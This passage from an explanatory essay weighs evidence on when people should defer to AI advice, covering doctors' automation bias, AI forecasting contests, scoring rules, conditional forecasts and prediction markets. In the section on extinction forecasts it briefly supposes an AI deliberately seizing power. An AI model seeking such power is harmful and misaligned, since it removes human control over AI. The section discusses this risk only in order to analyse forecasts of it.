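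Doctors may also discount advice simply because it comes from an AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary infection along with a test result. Some were told that the result came from an AI, and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick, a familiar urine test. The doctors changed their estimates of the chance of infection 41% less for the AI. For example, if a dipstick result moved a doctor's estimate from 50% to 70%, the same result from the AI would move it only to about 62%. About a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI, which could be reasonable caution about an unfamiliar tool. Those who did use it treated positive and negative results as equally informative when they were not, and prescribed more antibiotics as a result.

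Other trials have tested for the opposite mistake, following wrong advice, by planting errors in the advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half got sound advice and scored 84.9%. The other half got advice with errors planted in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points over all six cases, which implies a drop of about 28 points on the three with errors if the others were unaffected. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

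This trial shows that doctors can be misled even after training. It doesn't show that they would have done better without AI, because every doctor had access to it and AI advice in practice is seldom wrong in half of all cases.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Columbia University researchers found doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view. Deferring helps when the AI is right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second.

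But an AI that is asked second is more likely to repeat the doctor's diagnoses if it has seen them. The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. Even so, in a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answer and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would partly have been relying on their own opinion. A hospital could avoid this by giving the AI the case without the doctor's answer.

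### Whether experience helps

Experience made little difference to how much doctors gained in two of these trials. Years of practice did not significantly affect scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and in the skin study doctors at every level of experience improved. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the AI's suggestions helped less experienced doctors, while specialists did not improve.

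More experienced doctors seem harder to mislead, but bad suggestions still often mislead them. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced gave the correct rating only 20% of the time, and the very experienced 46%.

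A specialist who never changes their mind will resist all wrong advice but also reject any right advice that contradicts them, so resisting wrong advice doesn't show that a doctor knows when to override. A study would show that experience improves overriding only if experienced doctors rejected more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. The bail judges who overrode their formula well were no more experienced than their colleagues, so it would be unwise to assume that senior doctors have this skill.

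### When the right answer is a panel of doctors

Much of this evidence measures agreement with other doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Everett and colleagues, explains that only the final diagnosis had a predefined correct answer. Two doctors used their own judgement to grade the rest, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written each answer. They agreed closely, but a shared mistaken belief could have produced that agreement, as it did among the psychologists who read suspicion into drawings of eyes.

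For the generalists' plans, three doctors rated each possible action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. Their ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. However, the researchers had kept only cases where every specialist reviewer approved both the case and its recommendations, which made the test fair but also removed many of the cases where good doctors disagree. The raters considered only medical harm, so their ratings would not reflect how much the 88-year-old woman wanted to avoid dying in hospital.

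Scoring answers by how often they agree with a panel of doctors can rank an AI above a more accurate doctor. Suppose the panel is right on 85% of yes/no questions, and a doctor whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's is right on 90%. The doctor and the panel will agree on 78% of questions (both right on 76.5% and both wrong on 1.5%). An AI that always gives the panel's answer will score 100%, so the doctor scores 22 points lower despite being right more often. Real AI systems don't copy panels this closely, but they do learn from the same textbooks and guidelines as the doctors who grade them.

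A trial in Kenya shows why it is worth measuring patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients in primary care, to work with or without a language model, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. According to ReachMD, the officers with AI kept better records and made better treatment plans, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

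Because treatment failures were rare, the trial could have missed a small benefit from the AI. Epocrates reports that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit in such a setting. Each officer saw about 94 patients in the trial, of whom about two had a treatment failure, too few for an officer to learn when to trust the AI. A clinic that wanted to attract patients by overriding the AI well would struggle to show that it had overridden it well.

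### Do teams beat the better partner?

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for it in 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

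Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate. A person who is better at the task is probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong, so their overrides are more likely to help. Combinations lost accuracy when people had to choose between options. They seemed to improve results when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance.

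Part of the average loss may also be a statistical effect. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will still score higher in any given experiment by luck, and the team is then compared with that lucky score. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few used the kind of language model that doctors now consult. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer synthesis by Wang and colleagues, which found that doctors with language models do better on average than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and publication bias may have inflated it, since studies with good results are more likely to be published. The finding doesn't show whether doctors with AI do better than the AI alone.

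Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose a different use for the idea. They begin with the usual definition. If L is the average error, a team achieves complementarity on a set of cases when:

L(team) < min(L(person), L(AI))

In the skin study, the doctors' error rate was 29.2%, the AI's was 12.5% and the team's was 17.4%, so the team did better than the doctors but worse than the AI.

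Ferrario and colleagues point out that this test can be applied only once somebody knows the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to override the AI today. The test also requires no minimum accuracy. A doctor who is wrong 45% of the time and an AI that is wrong 44% of the time would pass if together they were wrong 42% of the time.

They therefore treat a record of complementarity as one sign that diagnosis by a doctor and an AI is reliable. A patient usually cannot check such a diagnosis, but may know how well such pairs have done in the past. According to a theory called reliabilism, people are justified in believing something if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. Other signs of reliability include good staff training, monitoring of errors and a well-chosen target for the prediction. Complementarity is not essential, since nobody could improve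 on a perfect AI, and it is not enough by itself. They add that a small gain may not be worthwhile if it requires doctors to spend much longer on each case.

This is a sensible use of past results, and it would suit breast screening, where hospitals eventually learn about many of their mistakes. It is less useful for the frail patient with a tumour. If a panel of doctors supplies the right answers, a record of complementarity shows only that the doctor and the AI together agree with the panel more often than either does alone. The proposal is also awkward for the trials above, because a patient who wants a correct diagnosis has reason to ask for the AI's answer if the AI alone is right more often than the doctor with the AI.

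### Predicting cost in place of illness

A team can also perform well at the wrong task. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and help from nurses. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

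Cost is a convenient proxy for illness because insurers already record it and sicker people generally cost more, but it also depends on how much care people receive. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the hospital had selected equally sick patients at equal rates, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

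The researchers found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with the patients' actual illnesses. Checking its accuracy would not have exposed the bias, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

The hospital sent doctors the names of patients whose scores were fairly high but too low for automatic selection, and the doctors decided whom to enrol using what they knew about each patient. Their decisions corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias, much less than a better choice of target would have. This supports the view that overriding an algorithm case by case is a weak remedy for a bad objective, but it isn't a reason to defer to the algorithm. Its recommendations were worse than they needed to be,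 and no one could have seen this from its accuracy figures.

### Whether doctors keep the skill to override

Doctors who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced an AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of those they examined without it. The date of the examination determined whether they used the AI, so they were not saving it for difficult patients.

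The drop is probably not due to chance, but lost skill is not the only possible explanation. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have been different. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. This suggests that something besides their unaided skill had changed. A stronger study would compare these centres over the same months with similar ones that did not introduce the AI.

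If the loss of skill is real, it matters most where the AI fails. A colonoscopy AI draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. When it misses a growth, the patient depends on the doctor to find it. A doctor who has come to wait for the boxes may miss it too, and will get no feedback at the time. Hospitals can test for lost skill by having doctors do some examinations without the AI and comparing their detection rates over the years.

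## Forecasters, and the questions that are never scored

A forecaster who gives a government a 70% chance of falling by March will know in March whether it fell. After a few hundred such questions, the forecaster has a scored track record, which bail judges and most doctors lack. AI forecasters now have records about as good as those of the best people, and anyone can consult one for a few dollars. People also want to ask them whether a new policy would reduce crime, or whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. On many questions of this kind, nobody has ever scored a forecaster, human or AI, so it is unclear how much a good record on other questions justifies deferring to one.

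### How a forecast gets its score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock realised that many experts make predictions too vague for anyone to check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes Tetlock's remedy, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Researchers can then score it. The best-known rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 80%:

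event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five, so a single score means little, and researchers average over many questions. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the score to expect is:

expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error. It is zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The rest is luck, which no forecaster can remove. It is greatest for events that are as likely to happen as not.

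Luck matters much more in some subjects than in others. Sports leagues try to keep their matches uncertain, for example by capping salaries so that teams stay evenly matched. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander calculates that prediction markets on sport beat a forecast of 50% on every question by about 0.04 Brier points. (In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast.) Professional forecasters on the website Metaculus, whose questions are mostly about geopolitics, beat it by about 0.13. A score therefore depends on the questions as well as the forecaster, so the fairest comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions.

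The Brier score is also a weak test of forecasts about rare events. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 10% loses an average of 0.0081 per question, exactly as much as someone who says 59% when the true chance is 50%. Yet the first mistake could lead a government to ignore a serious danger, while the second would seldom change a decision. Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It penalises the first mistake nearly nine times as heavily as the second, but exposing a mistake about rare events still takes many questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 events, we would expect one of them to happen if the forecaster is right and three if the true chance is 3%, and luck could easily hide that difference.

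### How AI caught up

Tetlock's research project called the people with the best records superforecasters. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that splits a question into parts, searches for evidence and combines several estimates. Its main advantage is how much research it can do. Telling the Future, a newsletter by the superforecaster Robert de Neufville, describes an AI from the company Preseen that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political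 questions, but he now thinks they are close.

The best AI came ninth in a 2025 contest with 2,975 entrants, most of them people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, and AIs had matched superforecasters on those by May. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. A system from the British startup Cassi now ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Across both kinds, the data could not distinguish the superforecasters' accuracy from that of Cassi's system or of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

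Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, objected that people and AIs had not answered the same questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute confirming that none of their questions were given to the newer models. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two groups, and says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they usually discuss and revise them in teams. Good Judgment sells forecasts that compete with the AIs', but its objection is sound, because the AIs would look better than they are if the newer questions were easier in a way the adjustment missed.

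Metaculus has run the kind of contest that Hatch asked for, though with its own professionals, called Pros, in place of certified superforecasters. A team of ten Pros and a team of the ten best AIs answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the AIs cannot copy them. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. On a yes/no question, −20 means that if the Pros gave the actual outcome 60%, the AIs gave it about 49%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season so far:

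| Season | AI team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros were still ahead in summer 2026, but by so little that it could easily be chance. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put the margin of error at about 3.6 points either way in the spring, when the teams had 99 questions in common. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions. People still do better in the individual rankings. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual AI in the summer, though Metaculus found that nine did in the spring.

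AIs also came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended on September 5, 2026. Hundreds entered the contest, which is open to anyone, and forecast such things as the price of crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winning AI came from Jeffrey Liang of Texas, who estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hindustan Times points out that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that no question runs longer than about four months.

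The Cup's results show that a cheap AI can beat hundreds of volunteers on short-range questions with clear answers. They don't establish whether the best AI is better than the best person, partly because luck plays a large role. Preseen's AI came third in the spring Cup but was 40th midway through the summer one. The results also don't cleanly separate people from machines, since many forecasters now use AI for their research, and some of the people Liang's AI beat had probably consulted one.

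Alexander thinks even an AI near the limit of what is possible would improve only modestly on today's markets. He estimates that if a market gave a 50% chance to something that later happened, such an AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%.

### Company planners who adjust a forecast

When the outcome of a forecast becomes known, we can see which overrides helped. In many companies, software forecasts demand for each product from past sales, and a planner may then adjust the forecast. Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). In three of the four, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average.

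Large adjustments tended to help the most, while small ones often did harm. A planner who cuts a forecast from 1,000 units to 600 probably knows something definite, such as that a supermarket has stopped stocking the product, which is close to Meehl's broken leg. If the planner only changes 1,000 to 1,030, it may just be a feeling that the figure looks a little low.

Downward adjustments were also much more likely to help than upward ones. Planners more often moved a forecast in the wrong direction when they raised it, which the researchers attributed to a general bias towards optimism. Pressure from sales staff who want plenty of stock might have a similar effect. Although these planners had sales figures to learn from, many still made small or hopeful changes that left the forecast worse.

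### A treaty at 1%

In July 2026, Alexander tried two AI forecasters for his Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He began with a project to end the common cold, asking how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. FutureSearch's AI took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. Preseen's answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster answered 5–10%.

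Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He belongs to a movement that had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He admits to an "uh oh" moment but did not give up hope. He decided that the question fell outside what AI forecasters are probably good at, and noted that AI experts, including many safety advocates, had done better than superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He concedes that this looks bad in an essay about people who will be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

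He had good reason to be cautious. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, the cases that produced the AIs' record differ systematically from the one he wanted to apply it to. The scored questions mostly resolve within months and concern familiar kinds of event, whereas a treaty like this one has no close precedent. The treaty question is also about a rare event, and a good average score is least informative about how well the AIs forecast those.

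The AIs may also have relied on help that a new question can't offer. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of .994 with the market prices it had been shown. In a test by the Financial Times on American interest-rate decisions, an AI forecaster did as well as the market but no better, and its own explanations said it had relied heavily on market-based figures. If an AI's record partly reflects the judgement of the people who set those prices, it will be less accurate where there is no market to consult. (Nobody has shown that the best current systems depend on prices to this extent.)

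But almost anyone could use Alexander's reason for setting the forecast aside to dismiss a forecast they dislike. He didn't raise the same objection to the forecast about colds, which also concerns an unprecedented project and won't resolve until 2040. He hoped for the treaty, and the company planners' experience suggests being especially suspicious of upward adjustments by people who hope for a good result.

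Forecasters have also been scored on plenty of political steps like the ones the treaty would require. Both governments would have to want it, negotiate a text, agree on inspections, get it ratified and put it into force. If each of these five steps had an even chance once the previous one had succeeded, the treaty would have about a 3% chance overall. People who look at each step separately can easily miss how quickly the overall chance shrinks.

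The alternative to the AIs' judgement was Alexander's own, and he has no record on treaties of this kind either. The mirror argument applies to him at least as much as to them. It would be different if he knew something definite that the AIs had missed, such as that the two governments had begun secret talks, but he mentions nothing like that.

The two AIs gave similar answers, but this is little extra reason to trust them, because such systems are often built on the same few language models and use the same news. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

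Alexander could have deferred in part. He doesn't give his own estimate, but suppose it was 10%. A common way to combine two probabilities is to average the logarithms of their odds. Giving the AIs the same weight as himself would have brought him down to about 4%, and giving them a quarter of the weight would have brought him to about 6%. Doubting that the AIs' record fully transfers is a reason to move less, but not moving at all makes sense only if he thinks the record is worthless here.

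Even full deference to the AIs would not have implied that his movement should stop, because neither estimated how much a campaign raises the chance of a treaty, which is what matters to a donor. If the 1% already includes the effect of the campaigning that people are likely to do, that campaigning can account for at most one percentage point. One point might be worth paying for if the treaty would prevent a great enough harm, and more money might raise the chance further.

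### The record on AI itself

Alexander's other reason was that forecasters have a poor record on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of Todd's examples and a forecast from a later essay on Astral Codex Ten.

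| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
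| When AI will solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 | 5% (top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026) | It did, in September |

Forecasters on Metaculus also gave AIs only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup that Liang's AI won.

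These misses are less independent than they look, because if AI improves faster than people expect, it will beat forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue at the same time. Some of the experts Alexander consulted therefore treat the misses as one large mistake, the kind even a good forecaster occasionally makes, and expect future forecasts to do better. Others suspect that the forecasting method is at fault. Good forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the present case. That works well when the world changes slowly, but in AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, that more computing power would keep producing better models, have been more accurate.

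Forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but correcting for that error could move the estimate for the treaty in either direction. If AI advances faster than they assume, governments might become frightened enough to sign sooner, or they might have less time to negotiate and more reason to race. A treaty is also a political response to AI, so the forecasters' record on technical progress may not be the relevant one, and Todd writes that most of them correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

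A user also can't simply ask the AI to make the correction. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that if someone tells an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly, it raises all its numbers for questions about AI without really working out what follows from the assumption.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

The donor's question about the treaty is conditional, meaning it is about how likely one thing is if another happens first. Most policy questions take this form. A city might want to know how much crime to expect if it cuts the police budget and if it doesn't. The city will do only one of these, so the other forecast is never scored. Forecasts about unlikely conditions are hardly ever scored. If researchers asked what would follow from each of 100 treaties, each with a 1% chance of happening, they could expect to score the answers for one of them.

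The forecasts that get scored are also a selected sample, because cities don't choose policies at random. A council that cuts its police budget may have done so because crime was already falling. The AI's record then shows how well it predicts crime in cities like that one, and its accuracy may be different in a city where crime is rising.

About a year before Alexander's essay of November 2026, the institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* passes on a reply from Cassi, which is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. Those customers are deferring to the forecasts, or at least paying for advice,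 before there is a public test of whether that advice is good.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision. Alexander's example is a party choosing between a moderate and a radical candidate. Suppose the next few years could go 100 ways, and half of them involve an economic crisis. The party is more likely to nominate the radical in a crisis, and a crisis also helps the party win, whoever its candidate is.

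| | Crisis | No crisis | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party nominates the moderate | Wins 9 of 10 | Wins 16 of 40 | Wins 25 of 50 |
| Party nominates the radical | Wins 32 of 40 | Wins 3 of 10 | Wins 35 of 50 |

The correct conditional forecasts are a 50% chance of winning with the moderate and 70% with the radical. Yet the moderate is ten percentage points more likely to win both in a crisis and without one. The radical looks better because a radical nomination is a sign of a crisis. The party needs a causal forecast, which estimates how much its choice changes the chance of winning when everything else stays the same.

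Prediction markets can't supply a causal estimate, because they can only pay out on observable outcomes, and nobody will observe the same election with the other candidate. An AI forecaster has no bets to settle, so a user can ask it the causal question directly. FutureSearch added this feature after seeing a draft of Alexander's July essay. But nobody can check the AI's answer, for the same reason that a market can't pay out on it.

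One proposed method is to build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. The party would ask for its chance of winning with each candidate, both in a crisis and without one, then compare the candidates within each case. The forecasts can also condition on other facts, such as whether the country is at war. Ten yes/no facts make 1,024 combinations, which would be far too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI. This removes the illusion in the table, as long as somebody has thought to include the crisis. If an important fact is missing from the list, the answer can still be wrong, and more computing won't reveal the omission.

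The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. A researcher can save a game halfway through and ask an AI how likely one side is to win if it declares war. The researcher then loads the saved game many times, makes that side declare war in half of the replays but not in the others, and compares the results. The party can never get this kind of evidence. The test is still noisy, and with 400 replays of each version, the measured effect of the war could be off by about seven percentage points either way.

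A game is simpler than a real country, and an AI that understands Freeciv may not understand elections. The institute aims only to measure how much accuracy AIs lose as they go from ordinary to conditional to causal questions, and that loss might be similar in both settings. This also assumes that results transfer from the game to the real world, which could be wrong if the real difficulty is spotting other possible causes, since a game has fixed rules and the AI may know all of them.

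### Forecasts that outlast the forecaster

Long-range forecasts go unscored because nobody wants to wait for the outcome. By the time anyone can score a forecast for 2076, the people who relied on it will have made their decisions, and the system that produced it will be long out of date. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) warns that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Alexander knows of one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but people, not algorithms, made those forecasts.

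In principle, researchers could remove everything an AI knows about recent decades and ask it to forecast them, a test no person could take. Forecasting startups already do this over short periods, giving an AI only the information available before some past event and rerunning it after each change to its instructions. They can repeat the same questions as often as they like, which no human forecaster could do. Over 50 years, the difficulty would be making sure that no later information had leaked. An AI that had seen a single later reference to the end of the Soviet Union would seem to have predicted it.

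Another approach is to score forecasts of nearer events. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for finding events in the next few years that would most change people's minds about a distant one. For the treaty, such an event might be an agreement to let inspectors into a few data centres. Forecasts of the early events would be scored, but there would still be no score for the judgement that inspections make a treaty much more likely. However, a forecaster who was repeatedly surprised by the early events would deserve less trust about the later ones.

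Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to score the forecast. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of harms ranging from a thousand deaths or the loss of a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Harford explains that people will be able to observe the smaller harms, which may provide evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters estimate that the chance of AI killing about a billion people is less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

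This would work well if large disasters were bigger versions of small ones, as great earthquakes are of minor ones. But an AI that deliberately seizes power would have little in common with one that causes a fatal accident through a software fault. A forecaster could be right about every accident for 20 years and still be wrong about a seizure of power, which is closer to what Hubinger fears.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these probabilities, because no validated method produces them. They don't object to forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that makes them. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that "the forecasters said 10%" would not be one even if the number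 were accurate. AI forecasters write out their reasons, as FutureSearch's did for the common cold, so officials could examine the argument without deferring to the number. But a government has to act on some view of the danger. If it does nothing because the estimates are unreliable, it is in effect treating the risk as small, and that judgement has no track record either.

People ask these questions anyway. *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* (Hanania, December 2026) describes a livestream in which Hanania and Metaculus's director of product asked the site's new forecasting tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool can forecast almost any question, and it gives a percentage whether or not anyone has ever scored forecasts on a similar question.

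### Can a market choose between AI forecasters?

If two AI forecasters disagree, Alexander suggests letting them bet in prediction markets and trusting the one that wins money from the other AIs. Someone who doesn't want to rely on any single AI can use the market price, which combines the views of all the AIs that bet. This is the competition argument applied to forecasting, and there are good reasons to accept it for short-range questions. The bets settle on public facts, there are thousands of them, and a company that loses money has a strong reason to improve its AI.

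But winnings are a rough measure of judgement. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, yet Preseen did not finish in the top five in the September Cup. FutureSearch, which came fifth, had made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June. An AI can earn a great deal by finding many small, neglected markets before anyone else does. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken the easy money. Traders can also profit from a badly worded question that pays out on a technicality, but neither this skill nor finding neglected markets would help much with the treaty.

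Alexander hopes that hundreds of AIs betting on each question will drive the error down to the theoretical minimum. The Metaculus contests give some reason to doubt this. Wilson found that in the summer contest, a team of all 274 AIs scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the −0.26 of the ten best. A market should do better than this simple pooling because the AIs that have won before have more money to bet. But it won't correct errors that the best AIs share, and many of them use the same language models.

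Markets are also weakest on the questions that most need a judge. Suppose a contract on the treaty costs 3 cents and pays a dollar if both countries sign within ten years, and an AI is sure the true chance is 1%. To bet against the treaty, the AI must put up 97 cents for an expected 99 cents a decade later. That return is about 0.2% a year, less than a savings account would pay. Unless the market pays interest on the stake, the price could stay at 3 cents even if every trader knew the true chance was 1%.

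Some disagreements cannot be settled by a bet. Alexander imagines one AI forecasting that JD Vance would be a great president and another that he would be a bad one. A market could take bets on unemployment or deaths in war under Vance, and over time it might show which AI is better at predicting those. But two voters could accept all of the market's prices and still disagree about whether he would be a great president. Alexander would like the AI to describe what the country might look like under each candidate and leave the voter to decide which is better, rather than name a candidate itself.

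## Investors and founders who take AI advice

A contract on a prediction market usually settles within months, while someone who invests in a new company may wait ten years to learn whether the investment was wise. Investors and founders still face strong competition. A fund that keeps choosing badly will struggle to raise money, and a shop that cuts its prices too far may have to close. If competition helps people learn when to defer to AI, it should help investors and founders, unless the results come too slowly.

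### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were raising money in autumn 2025, and all had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 summarized each project in about 500 words, leaving out its name and how much it had raised so far. The researchers posted the predictions online before the results came in.

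Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, a total of 870 comparisons per model, and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, who made three comparisons each and together covered the same 870. Three investors with MBA training and experience in fields such as banking and venture capital ranked all 30 projects on paper, without digital help, while being filmed.

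| | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by top five picks, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | .74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | .45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | .19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | .04 | 52% | Under 50% |

The gap between the best model and the best investor could be luck, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, while the best investor was one of only three, and picking the top performer afterwards exaggerates ability more in a larger group. Someone who had to choose a model in advance would have done a little worse. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 newer projects, without human participants, Gemini scored .63 and a version of GPT-5 scored .69. Both scores are well above the best human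 score on the first set.

Part of the task was easier than it looks, because physical products raised far more than apps, websites and other software. The medians were about $21,800 and $280, based on the amounts Csaszar and colleagues list for each project. A rule that ranks every physical product above all the software, and otherwise picks at random, gets about 69% of the pairs right, slightly more than the best investor. Such rules are easy to find in hindsight, but this one also gets about 67% right on the 26 newer projects. The best models beat it on the first set, so their predictions reflected more than whether a product was physical.

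Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of .67, lower than Gemini's own. Suppose two rankings have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and r₁₂ with each other. Giving them equal weight produces a correlation of roughly:

combined = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 × (1 + r₁₂))

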